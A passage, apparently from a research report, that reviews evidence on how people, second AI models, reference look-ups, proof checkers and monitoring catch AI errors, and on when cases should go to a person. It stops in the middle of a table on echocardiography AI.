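The counts follow from the percentages and average confidence scores that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new interface helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more errors, and they were more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the browser with either interface, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference.

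Another possible explanation is that the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. The new interface made the agent's account easier to navigate but added no information that could contradict it.

A larger experiment separates willingness to follow an AI from the ability to judge its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people decided whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some got only the verdict from the AI. Others also got its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, an explanation, or both. The table compares the verdict-only display with the one that included everything,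 and adds the signal detection measures, calculated from the group averages.

| | Verdict only | Separate assessments and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Catch rate | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| False alarm rate | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| Discrimination, d' | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Response bias, c | 0.31 | 0.56 |

People made more right decisions with the richer display, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors. Their ability to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones hardly changed. They made more right decisions because they followed the AI more often, and it was right more often than they were. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, better than either group.

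Seeing the separate assessments changed people's decisions only when the assessments agreed. On those cars, people who saw them overrode 25% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% for people who did not see them. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so one could easily repeat the other's mistake.

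Mishra and colleagues suggest that the displays showed participants how the AI had reached its verdict, but nothing more about the car. The participants never found out which of their decisions were right, so they could not learn whether disagreeing with the AI helped. Professional car dealers, whom the study excluded, might have used the same information better.

### Adding evidence about the case

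*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) directly compares explanations with evidence. In the study, 308 adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Each AI answer came with an explanation, links to three real and mostly accurate sources, both, or neither. The last column is again calculated from the averages.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' |
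|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation only | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources only | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

Without help, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones, which made d' negative. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources led them to reject more of the wrong answers and fewer of the correct ones, which raised d' by about 0.5.

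This is what one would expect if evidence exposes errors better than explanations do, but people still accepted 68% of the wrong answers when they had sources. One reason is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. More careful people may also be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

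Explanations also helped when they contained evidence against the answer. In one case, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People rejected 30% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, and 17% when it was consistent with the answer. Only three of the 12 questions had such a contradiction.

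A second opinion on each case is another kind of evidence. Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier tested physicians with AI training by giving them wrong advice, tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 such physicians six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. A randomly chosen half of the physicians also saw two cues beside the advice.

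The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light for each case. According to the trial's registration, three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

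Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could range from slight to large. The score also covers the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed, so it does not measure the share of errors they caught.

Everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which one helped. There are reasons to think it was the traffic light. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it cannot help a physician identify which three recommendations are wrong. Vicente and Matute also found, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, that stating an AI's error rate protected people from its mistakes better than stating its accuracy. But the accuracy figure may have helped physicians interpret the light, and the two may work only together. Testing this would require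 four groups: no cue, the accuracy figure alone, the traffic light alone, and both.

The traffic light gives the physician information that varies from case to case, but it is weaker evidence than a new test result. All three models rated the recommendation without any further facts about the patient, and one of them had also produced it. The errors were also planted, so the models were not rating their own mistakes. If several models make the same error, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

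None of these studies compared cognitive forcing with new evidence on the same errors. The indirect comparison favours new evidence, because sources helped people tell correct AI output from incorrect output, while richer displays of the AI's work mostly changed how willing people were to accept that output. The sources would presumably have helped more if people had looked at them.

### Making output cheaper to check

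A reviewer who has to open a 40-page document to check one sentence will often skip the check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An organisation can make both checking and correcting easier by changing the form of the AI's output.

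One change is to show each claim beside the exact passage cited for it, so the reviewer can compare the two without opening a link. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, which rules out invented quotations. It can't confirm that the passage supports the claim, so the reviewer still has to judge that.

Designers can also split the output into small units, with one claim per line and a separate button to correct each. Romeo and Conti report that in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people checked less when a dashboard gave each applicant a single overall score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality. But their decisions were no worse with the single score, so more checking doesn't always lead to better ones. Units can also be too small. One participant in the agent studies complained that the checklist left the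 context "very torn apart".

Assumptions should be visible where they affect the result. In the aquarium task, a line reading "child's ticket: no price found, estimated" would have shown the reviewer what to look up. Participants in the agent studies particularly valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. This works only if the agent records its assumptions, and a short list may only mean that it recorded few of them.

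When the AI has edited an existing text, the reviewer should see the changes marked against the original, which is the simplest way to expose a deletion. If the scribe's note had appeared as an edited version of the test result, with "null" struck through, the reviewer would have seen the change that mattered. The method works less well for summaries, which leave out most of the original on purpose. Marking every omission in a two-page summary of a 150-page record would mean marking almost the whole record.

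### A discharge summary with every statement linked

A discharge summary is the letter that tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. Suppose an AI drafts one with 20 statements from a record of 150 pages. If a reviewer needs a minute to find the evidence for each statement, a full check takes 20 minutes. If the relevant passage appears beside each statement and takes ten seconds to compare, the check takes less than three and a half minutes. Three of the statements might look like this:

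| Statement in the summary | Passage shown beside it | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in the right lung | X-ray report, day 1: "pneumonia, left lower lobe" | The summary names the wrong lung |
| No drug allergies | Admission form: "allergies: not asked" | The statement has no support |
| Furosemide 40 mg daily | Drug chart, day 2: "furosemide 40 mg daily" | Nothing, although a doctor halved the dose on day 5 |

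The first two errors would be hard to spot in the summary alone but are obvious when it appears beside the record. The third still goes unnoticed because the AI chose a genuine passage that was out of date. For facts that change during a hospital stay, such as doses and test results, the software should therefore fetch the latest entry by a fixed rule instead of letting the AI choose.

The links also fail to reveal a more serious error. On day 3, a scan report mentioned a small nodule in the patient's lung and recommended another scan in three months, but the summary leaves this out. A reviewer who checks all 20 statements against their linked passages will not find the omission, because no statement mentions the nodule. A participant in the agent studies described the same difficulty: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Romeo and Conti cite experiments in which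 people found it harder to notice what an AI had missed than its false alarms.

Suppose that 60% of the AI's errors contradict the passage beside them, 10% rest on an outdated passage and 30% are omissions. A reviewer who compares every statement perfectly and has a false alarm rate of 5% can catch at most 62% of the errors, which is the 60% that contradict the passage plus 5% of the remaining 40%. The reviewer may also see green ticks or neat rows of quotations and assume that the summary is complete.

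To find omissions, the reviewer has to work from the record to the summary. The hospital's software could list every diagnosis, abnormal result, change of medicine, unfinished test and recommended follow-up in the record, and mark the items that the summary does not mention. The reviewer would then decide whether each marked item belongs in the summary. If this list exposed two thirds of the omissions and the fixed rule exposed all the outdated passages, the highest possible catch rate would rise from 62% to about 90%.

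The list has its own drawbacks. A long hospital stay can produce dozens of abnormal results that don't belong in a summary, and a reviewer who has to dismiss them one by one will soon start dismissing them without reading. Simple rules may also miss the nodule if the radiologist mentioned it only in free text. If the patient told a nurse about a fall at home and nobody wrote it down, neither the links nor the list will show that it is missing.

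## What can check AI output when a person cannot?

Even a well-designed review depends on a person noticing the error, and some errors show no signs that a person could notice. Other checks can do part of the reviewer's work. Software can test an output against a fixed rule, a second AI model or a second person can judge the same case, and an organisation can track results over thousands of cases. How much these checks add depends on which errors they miss, and especially on whether they miss the same ones.

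### Looking up references

In *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, Bove (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz used an AI tool to polish a scientific paper, and the tool inserted a reference to a source that did not exist. Topaz leads a team at Columbia University that develops AI for health care, and he told Bove that he knew about hallucinations. A few weeks after he submitted the paper, the journal asked about the reference.

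Careful reading is almost useless for catching fake references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the ones Topaz's team found were on topic, correctly formatted, credited to real researchers and plausibly dated. But anyone can check whether a reference exists by looking it up, and so can software.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) used software to check references in 2.5 million biomedical papers from an open archive, covering January 2023 to February 2026. Of the papers' 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had an identifier from PubMed, a large index of medical research. The software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference printed in the paper. Filters, one of them an AI model, then removed mismatches caused only by formatting. The software searched four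 databases for the remaining titles. It classed a reference as fabricated if no database had the title, and as an ordinary citation error if the title existed under another identifier.

The search found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

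AI tools are probably not the only cause, since some fakes come from deliberate fraud or from paper mills, which are businesses that sell low-quality or invented papers. The count also leaves out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and nobody measured how many fakes the software missed among the rest. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that about 9% of the references the software had called fabricated were not.

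That precision is impressive because only about one in 24,000 references was fake. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured a 4.3% false alarm rate for the simplest automatic check, which only tests whether a reference's DOI (a permanent code for a publication) leads anywhere. At that rate, a check would have wrongly flagged about 4.2 million genuine references in the same material. *HALLMARK* also tested AI models on the same mixture of genuine and faulty references as the DOI check. The last column is calculated from the two rates.

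| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up | 22% | 4% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no look-up | 48% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no look-up | 92% | 16% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no look-up | 91% | 70% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.1, no look-up | 84% | 41% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 1.9 |

The DOI look-up misses most faults because it tests only whether a DOI works. A made-up title can carry a working DOI that belongs to another article, or no DOI at all. The models that could search databases tended to flag a reference too soon, after a single search found nothing, even though databases have gaps. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second automated search found that 8 of 75 references already classed as hallucinated were real.

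Kim and colleagues got the best results by combining the methods. A program with fixed rules settled the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to an AI model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the combination caught 99% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. They treat these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the test.

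*Citation integrity in the AI era* separates three things an editor needs to know: whether the cited work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether it supports the claim. Even a perfect look-up can check only the first two, and the third is the most important. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which audited AI answers to biomedical research questions, almost all the cited works existed, but one AI judge estimated that 11% of them did not support the claim beside them, and another estimated 16%. A journal that adopts automatic look-up should expect fewer invented papers but about as many misused ones as before.

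### Proofs, tests and wrong specifications

Mathematics has a much stronger mechanical check. Proof-checking programs such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so persuasive writing makes no difference. The statement and the proof both have to be in a formal language, but people can then rely on an AI's proof even if nobody has read it.

A proof checker can keep out errors that mathematicians miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began as a proof drafted by ChatGPT, which the AI system Aristotle turned into a Lean proof. The mathematicians noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after Lean had accepted Aristotle's version. A key construction lacked a property the argument needed. This puzzled them, because Lean should not have accepted a flawed argument. When they translated the Lean proof back into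 ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

But a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined about 10,000 formal problems from five widely used collections and their variants. Their software raised 4,833 warnings, many about copies of the same problem. In 398 cases it also proved that something was wrong, for instance that the statement was false.

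Some of the faults are easy to understand. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its formal statement left out the second part. Other faults came from Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and any number divided by zero is 0, so a formula copied exactly from a textbook can mean something different. Another statement had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with the original problem.

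A check against a wrong specification passes wrong work, and the result looks the same as a pass for correct work. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 formal statements, reports 291 corrections of statements that did not express what their writers meant, even though experts review every contribution. The project also tests statements mechanically. Contributors attach simple facts that should follow from each new definition, and AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When a prover found a very short proof of a famous open problem, the most likely explanation used to be a mistake in the statement. That assumption has become less safe as AI has improved at mathematics, so someone has to check whether the statement is correct.

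It also helps if the people who write the specification are not the ones whose work will be checked against it. When OpenAI published its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, the formal statement came from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical adaptations, so OpenAI could not have shaped it to suit the proof.

Sometimes the intention is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The published wording was vague, so at first nobody was sure that Aristotle had proved the version Erdős intended, and Lean could not settle the question.

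Workplace rules have the same limit. Suppose the hospital's software flags any dose of furosemide above 80 mg. The discharge summary described earlier listed 40 mg, although a doctor had since halved that dose. The software would miss the error because 40 mg is a normal dose. Catching it would require comparing the summary with the latest order. Similarly, recalculating an invoice can show that the total is right, but not that the goods arrived.

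Another weakness of software tests is that they cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 69 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The 48 versions that passed 200 random tests then failed 387 times on average in a trial of one million cases. A program with that failure rate will pass 200 random tests about 93% of the time.

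Ghanem argues that mechanical checks are limited by their coverage. A checker for one kind of fault doesn't detect the others, as the DOI look-up shows. But mechanical checks don't depend on what looks right to the AI. An invented reference is missing from the database even if any language model would find it plausible.

### Why two checks can miss the same errors

If one check misses 20% of errors and a second check also misses 20%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 4% get past both. That holds only if the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Let p be the share of errors that each check misses, and φ (phi) the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

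p² + φp(1 − p)

The first part is what independent checks would both miss, and the second is the price of their similarity. With p at 20%:

| Correlation, φ | Errors that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 20% |

The two middle values are real measurements, discussed below. At 0.60, the second check still removes about a third of the errors the first missed, but an organisation that assumed the checks were independent would expect it to remove four fifths.

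The failures of two checks can be closely correlated even if the checks never interact. Suppose 80% of errors are easy, and each check misses 5% of them, while 20% are hard, and each check misses 80% of those. Each check then misses 20% of all errors. Even if the checks miss errors independently within each group, both will miss the same 13% of all errors, nearly all of them hard. Ghanem applies this reasoning, which comes from older research on software reliability, to AI systems that check each other's work. A model is likely to accept wrong outputs for the same reasons that another model produced them.

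A second check's accuracy on the errors that the first check misses matters more than its average accuracy. A mediocre second check that works differently from the first can therefore be more useful than an excellent one that works the same way.

### A second AI model

An organisation can have a second model check the output against its source, or have it redo the task and then compare the two answers. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can process meaning, so it can detect that a letter about tonsillitis does not match a summary about diabetes. It can also check a 150-page record for every patient without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. This makes it useful for catching slips, contradictions and omissions, provided it has the evidence. A second model that transcribes the consultation again might catch the missing "null", but one that reads only the scribe's finished note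 is no better placed to do so than a human reviewer.

In the missile experiment, different models made some of the same mistakes. The 48 programs came from five agent systems and many different models, and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared faults to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

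They then let the programs vote in groups of three. A group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program. When two programs in a group have the same bug, they outvote the one that is right.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three models from three companies graded the harm done by AI agents. The models agreed closely, but all three missed a kind of escalating harm that a program with fixed rules had caught. The traffic light based on three models' confidence has the same weakness.

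Buying the second model from another company has limited benefit. Ghanem points out that companies train their models on overlapping public text, and cites research in which models rated their own output too favourably. Ghanem also cites work in which different models' errors grew more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, second models will catch more errors overall, but the remaining errors will become harder for any model to catch. An organisation should repeat its measurements whenever either model changes.

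Easy test cases can also make a second model seem to catch more errors than it does. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim. The researchers set its threshold so that it caught 90% of the mismatches they had made by pairing claims with other passages from the same paper. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of a harder set that people had judged to be mismatches. Adjusting the threshold for the harder cases brings the catch rate back up but sends more output to people for review.

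### A second person who has not seen the answer

In a blind check, a second person works from the original material without seeing the AI's answer, and someone else or a program compares the two answers. In the forcing designs described earlier, the same person judges first and may then defer to the AI. In the heart-sound trial, the final answers got worse while the first answers did not, so a blind check would have kept the better ones.

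Ghanem describes independence as a property of a pair, one that a person can lose by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how independent people are to begin with. It uses 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, plans that might be unsafe for a robot to carry out, and conversations in which an AI might be lying. At least three people judged each item, and the most common answer counted as the human one.

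Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. The researchers had deliberately looked for tasks that AI found hard. Only people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

On the held-out test items, human and model errors correlated at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60, as the table above shows. These correlations describe wrong answers to the same questions, and two checks on a third system's work might correlate more or less. As a rough guide, if each check misses 20% of errors, a model and a person together miss 10.6%, while two models together miss 13.6%. Adding a person is therefore better than adding a second model, but two independent checks would miss only 4%.

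#### What happened when people got help

The raters became less useful once AI assisted them. Shi and colleagues tested two methods of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons but without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

| Human accuracy | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Task in parts (Gemini) |
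|---|---|---|
| Items the model got wrong, no help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Items the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on items the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| All items, no help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All items, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |

With the assistance, people were right more often where the model was right, but their accuracy fell by about two fifths where it was wrong, which is where a second opinion is useful. In the last two rows alone, the assistance appears to have made little difference.

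Offering alternatives did not prevent this. In the lie-detection task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on its list was right, the raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. With the other method, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts of the questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

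The comparison between people with and without help was observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies in the summer of 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. The assistants also worked without web search, while the versions of the models used for comparison had it on two of the eight sets of tasks. That may help explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions. Still, the drop on the items the model got wrong is large, appeared with both methods, and is consistent with the randomised experiments on deference described earlier.

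#### Deciding who is right

If someone could always tell whether to believe the person or Sonnet, accuracy would rise to 78%. The study tested rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly by comparing the person's confidence with Sonnet's. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human group, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources alone.

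The rules failed because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Between a right answer and a wrong one, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, and the human raters agreed more on the right one 64% of the time. Chance would be 50%. Any rule that uses confidence to pass cases between AI and people has this problem.

A disagreement is still a useful signal that somebody should look again, but it doesn't show who made the mistake. On the items where exactly one side was right, the people were right 45% of the time and Sonnet 55%, so an organisation that always sided with one of them would get about half of these items wrong. A third check has to settle the disagreement, preferably with evidence that neither side had.

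Blind checking is an expensive way to find errors when the AI makes few of them. In the earlier queue of 400 outputs with two errors, a second person who works blind and gets 5% of cases wrong would disagree with the AI about 22 times, and would be wrong in about 20 of those. The organisation would also have paid for every case twice. Blind checking of every case therefore makes most sense where a missed error could do serious harm. Elsewhere, a random sample can show how often the AI and a careful person disagree.

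Long documents need a different kind of comparison, because two people's summaries of the same record will never match word for word. The second person could read the record and list the diagnoses, current medicines and follow-up appointments, and software could compare that list with the AI's summary. In the discharge summary case discussed earlier, this person would have a good chance of listing the scan for the lung nodule, because they would not have seen an AI summary that seemed complete.

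A blind second reader cannot make up for missing evidence or knowledge. If nobody wrote down the patient's fall at home, the second reader will not find it either. All 12 raters of the biology video accepted its mistake about how DNA is copied, so a thirteenth with the same background would probably have accepted it too.

### Monitoring results across many cases

Some malfunctions are visible only across many cases. A peer reviewer who handled ten biomedical papers a year would have come across a paper with a fabricated reference about once every 280 years at the 2023 rate, and about once every 28 years at the rate of early 2026. Even a reviewer who looked up every reference could not have noticed this tenfold increase, but it became obvious when Topaz and colleagues counted fabricated references month by month.

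An organisation monitors an AI system this way by recording what happened after each output, calculating how often the system was wrong, and raising an alarm when the error rate moves further from its usual level than chance would explain. Hardly anyone in the heart-sound trial remarked on it when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. A hospital that learned the true diagnosis for 200 patients would expect about 20 errors, give or take eight, at 90% accuracy and about 80 at 60%.

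Software can help estimate how common AI errors are even when nobody can say which outputs are wrong. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined references in four large collections of papers, including nearly 1.5 million preprints. Its software could not match some references to any known title, often because the source was not academic or the software had misread the reference. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The paper used the increase over the earlier level to estimate how many references were hallucinated, without judging any individual reference. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, and it doesn't tell an editor which references to correct.

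Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. Suppose an update doubles an AI's error rate from 0.5% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an organisation needs about 2,000 cases with known outcomes. At 400 outputs a day, collecting them takes five days if the organisation learns how every case turned out. If it learns the outcome of only one case in ten, it needs 50 working days, during which the AI makes about 100 extra errors. If outcomes take three months to emerge, as they may for a missed nodule, the alarm is delayed by another three months.

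Fabricated references show the harm such a delay can do. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) dates the sharp rise in them to mid-2024, and the study appeared in May 2026. By then, other papers had cited some of the fakes, and some had appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Someone must also have the authority and time to respond to an alarm.

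An organisation can get an earlier warning by tracking measures that are available immediately, such as how often the AI reports each diagnosis or how often blind second readers disagree with it. If the share of summaries that mention diabetes doubles in a week, the software may have changed, or the clinic may have started to see different patients. These early signals are therefore useful mainly for deciding where to look.

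Comparison with the past also misses faults that were there from the start. If an AI scribe has always dropped one "null" in a thousand, its error rate is stable. To find the fault, the hospital needs an outside standard, such as a sample of notes that someone has checked against the recordings.

The hardest requirement to meet is outcome data that do not depend on the AI. If an AI clears a patient and the hospital orders no further tests, nobody may learn that the AI was wrong, and the case will count as a success. The problem is worse when the outcome data come from records that the AI helped to write. A monitoring system that took its outcomes from patient files would have counted the AI's diagnosis of diabetes as confirmed once the false summary was in the London patient's file.

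## Which decisions should the AI make alone, and which not at all?

Every check described so far lets some errors through. An organisation can limit the damage by deciding in advance who makes which decisions. It can let the AI decide alone, have a person decide alone without seeing an AI's answer, or have the two decide together, usually with the AI proposing and the person reviewing. It can also bar the AI from a type of case, however confident the AI may be.

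In medicine, official advice mostly favours having clinicians and AI decide together. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. This is a reasonable default only if review improves decisions, and some evidence suggests that it often doesn't.

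### Limiting what an unseen error can do

Some restrictions on an AI system, such as an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers, reduce the harm from an error even if nobody notices it.

The hospital could let the agent recommend payments but not make them. Payments would then go out only as fast as people could approve them, so a fault couldn't empty the account overnight. But a wrong payment does the same harm whether the agent makes it alone or a reviewer approves it. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* mentions the same risk with language models that advise doctors, who may not catch a wrong recommendation. When errors are so rare that a capable reviewer approves most of them, limiting the agent to recommendations offers little protection against them.

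Limits on permissions and amounts work even when nobody is watching. If the agent can pay at most $500 per invoice and $5,000 per day, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten working days costs at most $50,000. Without the daily limit, the agent could make a thousand payments of $499. An agent that can pay only existing suppliers can't send money to a fraudster's new account. But a limit restricts only what it measures, so none of these would stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice for the same small order.

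Delaying an action before it takes effect limits harm only if something else reveals the error in the meantime, such as a nightly comparison of payments with deliveries. If that comparison reveals 70% of wrong payments within two days, a two-day hold saves the hospital's money in those cases but not in the other 30%. Delays suit payments and letters better than urgent treatment, where waiting is itself harmful.

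The hospital could also allow only actions that it can undo, such as archiving a record instead of deleting it. The harm then lasts only until someone finds the error, but that may take months. An action also can't be undone once people have relied on it. The London practice could correct the false diagnosis of diabetes in its patient's record, but by then the invitation to eye screening had gone out. If a doctor had prescribed diabetes medicine because of the summary, correcting the record would not have undone the medicine's effects.

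The strictest restriction is to ban the AI from cases outside the range it was tested on. A hospital might exclude children from a system tested only on adults, because nobody knows how often it would be wrong about them. The ban prevents all harm from the AI's errors on those patients. The software should enforce it using facts that don't come from the AI, such as a date of birth, because the AI may be just as confident about a child as about an adult. People then have to handle the excluded cases, so the ban's benefit depends on how well they do so.

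### When should the AI pass a case to a person?

Within the tested range, an organisation can divide the work case by case. A deferral rule lets the AI answer some cases and pass the others to a person. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong about a case, h the probability of an error if a person handles it, L the loss from a wrong decision, and C the cost of the person's work. On average, a case costs pL if the AI decides alone and hL + C if a person handles it. The AI should therefore decide alone when

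pL < hL + C

or, after dividing by L, when p < h + C/L. If a wrong decision costs 10,000, people get 3% of cases wrong and their work costs 50 per case, the threshold is 3% + 50/10,000 = 3.5%.

| AI's error probability, p | Average cost if the AI decides | Average cost if a person decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 350 | AI |
| 3.2% | 320 | 350 | AI |
| 5% | 500 | 350 | Person |
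| 20% | 2,000 | 350 | Person |

The AI has a 3.2% chance of being wrong, slightly higher than a person's. It should still decide, because its extra errors cost 20 per case and the person's work costs 50.

Under this rule, the AI may be the right choice even when the stakes are high, although people often assume that such cases need a human decision. If L is 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 3.005%. The cost of the person's time then hardly matters, and the case should go to whichever of the person and the AI is less often wrong. If L is only 500, the threshold rises to 13%. A restriction that makes an action reversible, and so reduces the loss from 10,000 to 500, therefore lets the organisation leave many more cases to the AI.

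The human error rate, h, is the hardest number to get right because it has to describe the cases the AI passes on, which will often be difficult for people too. If people get 20% of those cases wrong, the threshold for them is 20.5%, not 3.5%. The rate also differs between a person who works alone and one who reviews the AI's answer, so an organisation has to measure both. Because the rule uses averages, it can't rule out a loss too large for the organisation to accept, so the organisation also needs a limit or a ban to prevent such losses.

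### Confident errors

The rule also requires a value for p, which usually comes from the AI's own confidence. This works only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that the AI is wrong in about 1% of the cases where it reports a 1% chance of error. An organisation with enough past cases with known outcomes can correct a system that is too confident overall.

However, calibration on average is not enough. Suppose an AI reports a 1% chance of error in each of 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong, which matches the rate it reported. Twenty of the cases are of a kind that its training did not include, and it gets six of those wrong. Its error rate on these unusual cases is 30%, so each one costs 3,000 on average if the AI decides and 350 if a person does. Under the rule, the AI still decides all twenty, because 1% is below 3.5%. Changing the threshold will not fix this, because the AI reports the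 same confidence for the unusual cases as for the other 980.

Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, tested two AI models that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A value above 50% is roughly normal, and one below 40% indicates a serious form of heart failure. The test used 4,010 videos from 1,208 patients at a hospital that had supplied no training data for either model. EchoNet's estimates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and those of PanEcho, a newer and broader model, by 6.3.

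Some of the patients had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes the heart show up differently on the scan. EchoNet's training videos included no such scans. Its average error on them was 14.8 points, and it estimated an ejection fraction between 50% and 70% almost regardless of the true value. A reviewer who saw only that number would have had no reason to doubt it, because it was typical of a healthy patient. These patients had weaker hearts on average, with an ejection fraction of 51.5% against 58.7% for the rest, and 52% of them were obese, compared with 29% of the others. PanEcho, whose training probably included a few contrast scans, was off by 8.3 points.

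Kabra and colleagues then tried to make the models abstain when they were likely to be wrong, which the paper calls selective estimation. They trained a separate program on past errors to recognise scans similar to those that had produced errors, rather than using the models' own confidence estimates. They tried four ways of describing the scans to this program, and the best used EchoNet's internal representation of the video. The table shows the average error on the examinations that the AI still answered, in patients who were not in the program's training data.

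| Share of examinations the AI answers | EchoNet's error, in points | PanEcho's error, in points |
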